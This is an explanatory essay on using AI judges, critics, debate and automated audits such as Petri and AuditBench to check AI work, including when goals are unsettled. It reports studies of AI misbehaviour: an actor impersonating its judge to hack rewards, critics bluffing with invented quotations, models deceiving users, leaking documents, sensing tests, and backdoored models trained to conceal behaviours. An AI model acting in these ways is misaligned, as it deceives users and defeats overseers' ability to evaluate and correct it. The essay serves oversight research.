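# Using AI Evaluators to Judge AI Work When the Goal Is Unsettled

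## What is missing when nobody can say whether an AI delivered what was wanted?

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores, criticises, debates or audits the work of another AI system. Developers use evaluators to train and test their models, and software companies use them to review code. Demand has grown because AI systems now produce more work than people can read, and some of that work is too difficult for most people to understand. When everyone agrees on what a good result looks like, the main worry is whether the evaluator can recognise one. Evaluation is harder when the people who ordered the work have not decided what they want.

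The *principal* is the person or body that an AI system acts for and whose goal it should serve. The *actor* is the AI system that does the work, and the *evaluator* is the AI system that examines that work. The *judge* is the person or model that gives the final verdict. The *target* is the standard that at least partly determines what counts as success.

A city council can stand in for the principal throughout. The council asks an AI system to redesign its bus network to "serve residents better". It has never ranked total ridership against coverage, the share of residents who live near a stop. The AI comes back with three plans (the figures are fictional):

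| Plan | Trips per day | Residents near a stop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 70% |
| B | 80,000 | 95% |
| C | 75,000 | 68% |

Plan C is worse than both A and B on daily trips and on coverage. Choosing between A and B means trading 20,000 daily trips against 25 percentage points of coverage. If the council is willing to trade at a constant rate, the choice depends on whether a point of coverage is worth more or less than 800 trips a day, a number the council has never thought about.

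Real transit agencies often face this choice. In Human Transit's *Basics*, the transit planner Jarrett Walker imagines a town with 18 buses. If the planner puts them all on the busiest streets, buses come often and many people ride, but parts of town have no service. Running a route down every street puts everyone near a stop, but makes the wait too long for almost all of them. The two networks cost the same to run. "There is no technical answer," Walker writes, and most agencies have no clear direction about which goal to pursue. For the same reason, Human Transit's *Abundant Access* (2013) leaves such choices to elected boards, so the principal here is the council, not its engineers.

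### The knowledge gap and the target gap

When a principal cannot say whether the work is what it wanted, there may be a *knowledge gap* or a *target gap*. In a knowledge gap, the principal has a standard but cannot tell whether the work meets it. In a target gap, the principal has no settled standard to check the work against, and the goal is called an *unsettled goal*.

Either gap can occur without the other. If the council had voted to maximise ridership and nothing else, it would still have to take the forecast of 100,000 trips on trust, unless someone at city hall could examine the model behind it. And if every forecast were certain but the council had not voted on a goal, it still could not say whether A or B was what it had asked for.

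Economists have long studied the knowledge gap through *credence goods*, services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them, such as many repairs and medical treatments. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, treats AI advice as a credence good. Each consumer in the experiments has either a big problem or a small one, and only the expert knows which. The consumer earns a payoff of 10 if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, so the goal is clear. The knowledge gap alone still did damage. When AI models played both roles and no rule obliged the experts to solve the problem, no transaction succeeded. The AI experts priced aggressively and set out to cheat, and the AI consumers stayed out of the market.

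People can lose track of whether an AI delivered what was wanted because it acts faster than they can review or because it works outside their expertise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes both as strains on supervision. Software provides good evidence about speed. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The company reached that target in the tenth month, but the load on each code reviewer also doubled, and within months of the order automated review covered more of the code than human review did. AI use wasn't randomly assigned, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But AI evaluators had taken on much of the reviewing before anyone had settled how far to trust them.

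*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates *crisp* tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from *fuzzy* ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can easily tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though it is hard to write down the criteria. The worrying fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves.

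There may be no fact about how many bus trips a point of coverage is worth to this council. The physicists, by contrast, had a knowledge gap, since there was a fact about the aether and they had it wrong.

An unsettled goal also differs from a settled one that the principal communicated badly. If the council had voted last year to spend 60 percent of its service on ridership and 40 percent on coverage, but left this out of its instructions, the AI could fix the problem by asking one question. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, takes fully specified tasks, deletes information such as the final goal or the required deliverable, and scores the agent against the original task. This method depends on knowing the complete instructions, which don't exist when the goal is unsettled.

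### Why complaining and correcting can fail

Most people get what they want from suppliers without writing down a standard. They look at the result, complain about what is wrong and wait for a correction. This works when the customer can see a fault and recognize it as one.

When there is a knowledge gap, nobody complains about bad work because nobody can tell that it is bad. If the actor's forecast counts every passenger who changes buses as two trips, plan A looks better than it is, and the council is pleased with the AI's work. Repeating the process can make things worse. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly argues that poor grading on hard-to-check tasks has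 taught today's models to pursue the appearance of success. Events eventually expose many errors, as experiments did with the aether, but that helps little when the first mistake does great damage.

With a target gap, there may be many complaints, but they conflict. A resident on the edge of town objects to plan A because no bus comes near the house, while a commuter on the main road objects to the wait under plan B. Both are right about the facts, and fixing one problem makes the other worse.

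The planning theorists Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called problems like this "wicked", as opposed to "tame" ones such as solving an equation. A chess player knows when the problem is solved, but a planner stops when time, money or patience runs out, and the many parties entitled to judge the plan will judge it differently. They also thought that deciding how to measure performance was the wicked part of planning, and very likely more essential than searching for the best plan under that measure. An AI that excels at the search still hasn't decided how to measure performance.

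They doubted that trial and error could solve the problem, because nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. Bus routes are easier to change, so the council could run plan A for a year and then reconsider. It would learn how many people rode and who was angry, but it would still have to decide how much the anger of people without a bus should weigh against the extra trips.

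### The reply: let other AI systems check

A common reply is that AI can supply the feedback that people cannot. The strongest version combines several claims, the first of which is that checking work can be much easier than doing it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. Where people could not evaluate the outcomes unaided, agents from an earlier round of training would help them. Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and any layperson can see whether a website works, even if a team of engineers spent years building it. Wei also acknowledges that some work is harder to check than to do. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and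 broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Finding a fault can be easier still, since one serious fault may be reason enough to reject a plan. People can also often confirm a fault that they would never have found themselves. The council could not have audited the demand model, but it can understand the error when an evaluator points out the double-counted passengers.

AI labour is also cheap. A council could plausibly run twenty AI evaluators overnight to look for flaws in each draft of its bus plan, but it would not hire twenty consultancies to do the same. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI code reviewer that was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day in October 2025. It commented on 36 percent of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46 percent of those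 comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53 percent of its comments on human-written changes. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs in a test set even when it used a small fraction of the computation that had gone into writing the code. That set held only bugs that people had already identified, so the result doesn't show how well the reviewer finds bugs that people miss.

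Finally, the principal can reward evaluators for exposing faults in the actor's work, which gives them an incentive to search for problems. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, similarly gives each side a reason to attack the other's weak points.

Defenders of the reply can also dispute the target gap. Leike and colleagues observed that users often understand their objective only implicitly, but assumed that a model could learn users' intentions accurately enough from their feedback. An evaluator might learn the council's intentions the same way. However, they set aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them, and those questions are a large part of a council's business.

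AI code review is routine, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using the more elaborate protocols in production. The field calls the problem *scalable oversight*, and the definition quoted in that paper describes a knowledge gap, since it concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Jan Leike, the lead author of the 2018 paper, was optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (early 2026), suggesting that researchers could often write down criteria, let an AI optimise against them, and refine them until they became hard to cheat. Leike also reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after much of a year's work on them.

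### What an evaluator scores against

The best support for an evaluator is an *answer key*, a set of correct answers fixed independently of the evaluator, against which anyone can check its verdicts. Competition mathematics has one, so researchers can measure how often an evaluator is right. But the first condition Wei lists for easy verification is that "everyone agrees what good solutions are", and there is disagreement about that even within the council.

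Without an answer key, developers usually give the evaluator a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for scoring work. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, add that the criteria should be explicit and separately checkable. A rubric makes scoring more orderly, but someone has to choose what goes into it. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for testing and repairing rubrics, starts from the fact that changing the rubric changes the measurement of quality, even when the AI judge stays the same. For the bus plans, a rubric might give up to seven points for ridership and three for coverage, with each plan scored in proportion to the best plan on that criterion. Plan A then beats plan B by 9.2 to 8.6, but if the weights are swapped, B wins by 9.4 to 8.2.

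Any score also invites *reward hacking*, which means raising an evaluator's score without doing the intended task better. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, had to guard against this in a task that asks agents to build an interpreter for the language Lua. If every test program were supposed to run to the end, an interpreter that ignored failed checks would pass every test. The benchmark therefore includes programs that must stop with an error.

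Evaluators that are language models have no such clean fix. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write short stories, using a grader built from the same small model. A much stronger model stood in for the human expert. The expert's ratings rose at first but were falling within a few hundred training steps, while training continued to optimise the model for the grader's scores. Even at its best point, training with the weak grader achieved only 8 percent of the improvement that came from training on the expert's own scores. On a second task, planning AI safety experiments with a more capable model and grader, the figure was 39 percent.

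The obvious way to game the council's coverage measure is to put a stop near every home and send one bus a day. That plan would score very well, but whether it counts as cheating depends on what the council meant by coverage. An unsettled goal can therefore make it hard even to tell a hack from an honest answer.

### Two objections to the reply

An evaluator needs a goal to score against, and here the principal has not yet formed one. An evaluator that chose between plan A and plan B would have to take its standard from somewhere else, such as its training or the author of its rubric.

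The other objection is that the evaluator may share the actor's blind spots, since the two are often trained on similar data and in similar ways. Its approval might then only reflect the actor's *framing*: the choice of which question to ask, which options to compare and which considerations to count.

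## How do AI critics and debate produce feedback, and how well do they work?

How serious those objections are depends on what the evaluators do. In the simplest procedure, an AI judge scores the work. Critique adds a second AI that points out faults before the judge decides. In debate, two opposing AIs respond to each other's arguments, and each can win only if the other loses.

### Scoring by an AI judge

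A developer who has nobody to grade an actor's answers can use a judge model to train it. The judge reads the question, the actor's answer and some instructions, then returns a verdict. Software turns the verdict into a number, and training makes the actor more likely to produce answers like the ones that scored well. This is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF. Because verdicts can vary between runs, developers may run the judge several times and average the results. If six of eight runs accept an answer, its score is 0.75.

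*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that, in earlier work, strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time. But they also favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they had written themselves. Each of these biases gives the model being judged an opportunity for reward hacking.

### Adding a critic

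A critic reads the same work and writes down what is wrong with it. The judge then reads both the work and the criticism, and so only has to confirm, rather than find, a fault like the double-counted passengers.

Saunders and colleagues studied AI critiques of summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues studied AI critiques of AI-written code in 2024. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critiques helped people find flaws, but the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. The models in these studies are long obsolete, but AI critics in the newest experiments also invent problems.

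A judge who can't check the work may not be able to check the criticism either. One remedy is to have another AI critique that criticism.

### Debate as a game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, followed this idea to its natural end. If criticisms can have flaws, and criticisms of criticisms can too, the exchange should continue until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for a person to settle. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, proposed a game between two AI debaters:

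1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing".
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each debater better at winning.

The debates are for training. Once training is over, the developer can stop at the second step and just take the answer.

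Debate relies on a claim by Irving and colleagues that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Experiments are needed to test the claim.

Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali, only the one line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive. (The example takes for granted that the judge can rank any two destinations once the facts are out.)

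The same principle could let a weak judge follow a debate about work that is too large to check. Suppose Alice defends the forecast that plan A will carry 100,000 trips a day, and Bob says this is too high. Alice must then say how many of the trips start north of the river and how many start south. If her total is wrong, at least one of these numbers is also wrong, and Bob picks one that is wrong. Alice then splits that number, and so on, while a council member only has to check that the parts add up each time. After about 17 even splits, the dispute is about a single trip, and the council member can see that it is the second half of a journey the forecast has already counted. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting the prime numbers in a range too large to search.

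In 2018 no AI could hold such a debate in words, so "AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. Two debaters took turns revealing those pixels. One argued for the right digit, and the other, the liar, argued for a wrong digit it had to name in advance. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when the debaters chose them. Accuracy fell to 74.4 percent when the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, so the judge always had some evidence it could trust.

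### What the theory shows and assumes

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about debate, which they offered only as an analogy. It replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The problems that such a program can solve alone form a class called P. If one AI gives it a solution to check, it can handle problems in the class NP, such as large sudokus. If two AIs debate in front of it, it can handle PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. One example is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

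The proof describes what it means to have a winning strategy. Let H be the judge's program, q the question, and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the debaters' statements. Alice, who speaks first, can force a win exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement, and an answer to every reply Bob could make, that lead the judge to accept her claim. By a textbook result, every problem in PSPACE has this form for some choice of H. So a judge that could never solve such a problem alone can still get the right answer by watching two perfect players.

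The players must play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. The judge must apply H without error, and H must already determine which answer is right.

Theorists have tried to remove the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to a problem that Barnes pointed out in 2020. A dishonest debater can build an argument containing a flaw that an equally capable opponent cannot find efficiently. In the bus example, Bob might know that the total is wrong but not be able to tell which half contains the error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gave rules under which the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger reward even with limited computing time, but these rules cover a narrower class of problems.

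Li and colleagues' own rules let the critic object to fragile arguments. Suppose an AI doing social science claims that 66 of 99 published papers, a majority, support one of its assumptions. If most of the papers do not support it, at most 49 do, so the AI is wrong about at least 17 of its 66. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of exposing an error, and ten picks would miss every error only about one time in twenty. But if the AI claims only 50 supporting papers, a single error would overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, an AI that relies on an argument this fragile loses the debate. Li and colleagues proved that honesty is then the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does.

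The theory also estimates how little the judge might have to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a scheme in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a computation of s steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, enough to locate the step and look up its result and two inputs. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. These debaters are again all-powerful, so Bob never overlooks an error.

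Irving and colleagues worried about how human judges differ from H. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Some decisions require weighing many pieces of evidence together, while a debate follows one line of argument. They also admitted that training an AI to be as convincing as possible "sounds dangerous".

### Training an AI against a weaker judge

Most early experiments had existing models debate without training them to win, so they could not show whether debate prevents reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran full debate training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026.

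The actor was a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not learn during the experiment. The tasks were math problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement, not for training. Working alone, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The actor started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

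In the baseline, the solver wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. In the debate version, the solver's model also played a critic, which wrote a short critique of the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. One further run rewarded the model directly for correct answers, to show how much it could learn with the answer key.

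| What the model trained on | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after a critique (debate) | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain is small in absolute terms, about two percentage points, and is based on only three baseline runs and four debate runs. The researchers calculated a 99.87 percent probability that debate was better, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

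Debate and the baseline differed more after accuracy peaked. Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. In the baseline, this correlation fell steadily, and the actor's scores kept rising while its accuracy declined, which is characteristic of reward hacking. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. A developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training, so a method that doesn't collapse is more valuable than the two-point difference alone would make it.

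Without a critic, the actor learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge. It did this about 90 percent of the time by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Simpler remedies did not work. When the researchers asked the judge to pick the better of two solutions, the actor started hacking sooner. Making the actor write numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

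Debate itself worked only when critiques were limited in length. In preliminary runs, the critic could write as much as it liked. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, backed by penalties, stopped this. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment on easier problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms.

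Even with the limits, the critic did not become an honest reviewer, although its default instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It had learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem. Training rewarded the critic only when the solver lost, and this incentive overrode the instructions.

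The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Against this judge, the critic mostly bluffed, sometimes inventing quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to what the normal judge had reached with a single critique.

Another test bears directly on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers used the true answers to train a critic, rewarding it when it led the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, even though one trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well. Being able to recognize a correct solution was therefore not enough to persuade the judge, possibly because the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent.

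### When a critic helps

In a May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues asked when debate improves a weak judge's verdicts if nobody trains the debaters. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Three pairs worked on competitive programming problems and two on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. A proposer gave an answer and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also ruled after hearing only the proposer, a setup researchers call *consultancy*.

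On three of the five pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. On the other two it made no difference. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. In training, this is more valuable than stopping the judge from rejecting right ones, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces the actor's bad reasoning.

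In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the unsuccessful pairs, neither was true. One unsuccessful pair consisted of two open models from OpenAI. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, its judge had verified the answer in 67 to 82 percent without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, because it had begun to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check for both conditions before relying on a critic.

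On the successful pairs in Elasky and colleagues' study, judges reached the same verdict after the opening statements as after the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. A reply did help the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' study, where the critic had learned through training to bluff, which gave the solver something to rebut. Elasky and colleagues' critics had no such training.

### People as judges

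People who believe an AI is usually right may stop looking for its mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. They gave 192 people access to a language model and told them it was correct most of the time, but not always. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model answered three of the four correctly.

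People were right about 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking to the model. Had they accepted the model's answer every time, they would have scored 75 percent. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a very short form of debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it made them less inclined to follow the model, and they were right more often when the model was wrong. That last comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but it matters because oversight is meant to catch the model's errors. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

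Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. The participants probably benefited from knowing things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Full debates have produced more encouraging results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and synthetic embryos. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other over three rounds, each defending one of the two statements in at most 100 words per turn.

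The main result comes from 92 people who each judged one debate. Before reading it, 41.3 percent of them chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6 percent did. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong.

Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference chance could easily explain, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

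More than four in ten people still chose the false statement after the debate, so debate didn't make them reliable judges. The debate group also started ten points below the adviser group, which left it more room to improve. Pooling opinions helped. When the researchers combined the votes of three people and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it.

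Results for AI judges were mixed, even before the researchers gave them false beliefs to overcome. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though not by a statistically significant amount. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and the stronger models probably had many of these facts already.

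Their panels of AI judges give another reason to doubt that the truth has an advantage in argument. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 percent of the time.

### Success so far depends on an answer key

All of these favourable results come from tasks with known answers. MNIST has labels, mathematics problems have reference answers, and Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources. The researchers avoided politically polarised topics partly because these often lack an objective truth. A debate on such a topic might change people's minds, but this would not show that they were judging better.

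This research therefore gives the council some reason to use a debate to check whether the forecast for plan A counts passengers twice. It doesn't show whether a debate would help the council decide if plan A is better than plan B, because no experiment here measured how well judges do when the right answer depends on priorities that nobody has set.

Kenton and colleagues likewise warn about their own result that tasks involving value judgments or ambiguous correctness may behave differently from mathematics. Given "the lack of an objective truth anchor", it may be much harder for an AI judge to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive, flattering or plausible. They consider the most critical open question to be whether the benefits of debate carry over to tasks without verifiable answers.

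## What do automated audits look for, and who decides?

Debate needs a claim that two sides can dispute. But developers also want to know what a model does when nobody has asked it to defend anything, such as whether it lies about its own work or takes drastic steps without being told to. To find out, they run *automated audits*, in which AI agents search another model for unwanted behaviour and an AI judge usually scores what they find. People still have to decide what counts as unwanted.

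### How an audit runs

Anthropic released an open-source auditing tool called Petri in October 2025. An audit with Petri has four steps:

1. People write *seed instructions*, short descriptions in ordinary language of situations they want to explore.
2. An AI agent called the auditor builds a scene from each seed. It invents a user, writes the standing instructions for the model under test and supplies imaginary tools.
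3. The auditor talks to the model, playing the user and making up whatever the tools return. If the model pushes back, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else.
4. A judge model scores the transcript on a fixed list of dimensions, such as deception and flattery. People then read the most worrying transcripts.

Before the council hires an AI to redesign its bus network, someone could write a seed in which the model is forecasting ridership and finds that a contractor has billed the city for trips it never ran. The auditor would write the invoices, the emails and the council's requests. The judge would score what the model did about the fraud.

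Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, used 181 seeds. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, each ran every seed once, producing 362 transcripts per tested model. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript, for 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it when questioned.

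In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, which has 38 built-in dimensions. Users can replace these and the seeds with their own. Because whoever runs an audit still chooses what to look for, a neutral owner doesn't make the audit neutral.

Anthropic's audits of its own models are much larger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. An April audit used 2,300 sessions, according to the online summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*. An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, judged the September sessions. Overall, it found slightly more misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Opus 5, but less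 than in Mythos 5 itself.

### Why the scores only compare models

Anthropic treats Petri's scores as relative. They can show that one model deceives users more than another, but not how often either does so in ordinary use. The absolute score depends on how many of the seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

Suppose that 10 of the 181 seeds give a model the chance to leak documents, and it does so in five of them. If a leak scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the model averages 5/181, or about 0.03. Adding ten more seeds of the same kind raises the average to 10/191, or about 0.05, although the model has not changed. A second model that leaks every time scores twice as high as the first in both audits, so their ranking stays the same. But if one model leaks evidence of fraud and another leaks evidence of pollution, the mix of seeds determines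 which looks worse.

The wording of a seed also affects the results. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote seeds to be more realistic and added a filter that sends implausible moves back to the auditor. Several models then scored lower on "unprompted initiative", meaning surprising, high-impact actions that nobody requested. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the temptation now came later in the conversation, surrounded by mundane material, and some models missed or ignored it. The lower scores therefore don't show that these models were more restrained.

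Anthropic wanted more realism because models often notice that they are in a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed an AI judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to identify the audit. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose wrong half the time. With Petri's ordinary coding audits, it chose wrong 4.6 percent of the time. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised this to 32.8 percent, and the model under test cheated about as often as before. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the same resources and a rewritten seed raised the rate to only 19.3 percent, because the situation itself looked like a test.

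Newer models are more likely to suspect that an audit is a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of that model's audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, evidence from inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A model might behave better to pass the test, or worse because it thinks nobody can be hurt.

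### Audits with an answer key

Nobody knows in advance what is wrong with a new model, so an ordinary audit has no answer key. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made one by planting the behaviour themselves. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which gave 56 models in all.

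The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work, it listed ten guesses. A run succeeded if an AI classifier, which had been given the planted behaviour, found it among the guesses. This is a generous test, because in a real audit nobody could say which of the ten guesses was correct.

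The most useful tools made the model produce text in unusual ways. In text completion, the model continues a passage outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it is forced to begin its reply with chosen words. In the "assisted" versions, a second AI wrote many varied prompts for the tool and returned all the results.

| What the investigator had | Successful runs |
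|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |

User sampling exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the model was made to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped with some models, but none matched the assisted tools overall.

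Success varied widely around these averages. On the models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession, success averaged 22.2 percent across tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their models best resemble a future model with a real hidden fault. They also warn that planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges on its own.

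The same three tools were no better than plain chat when the investigator had to write its own prompts. The investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term *tool-to-agent gap* for cases where a tool surfaces good evidence but the agent doesn't use it. For one model trained to cheat on programming tests, a tool that reads internal activity pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheating. Another model was trained to become peppier as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described its rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

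The argument that AI can supply missing feedback depends on checking work being easier than doing it. Sheshadri and colleagues found it easy to check whether evidence supported a suspicion, but hard to come up with the right suspicion, which an auditor must do first.

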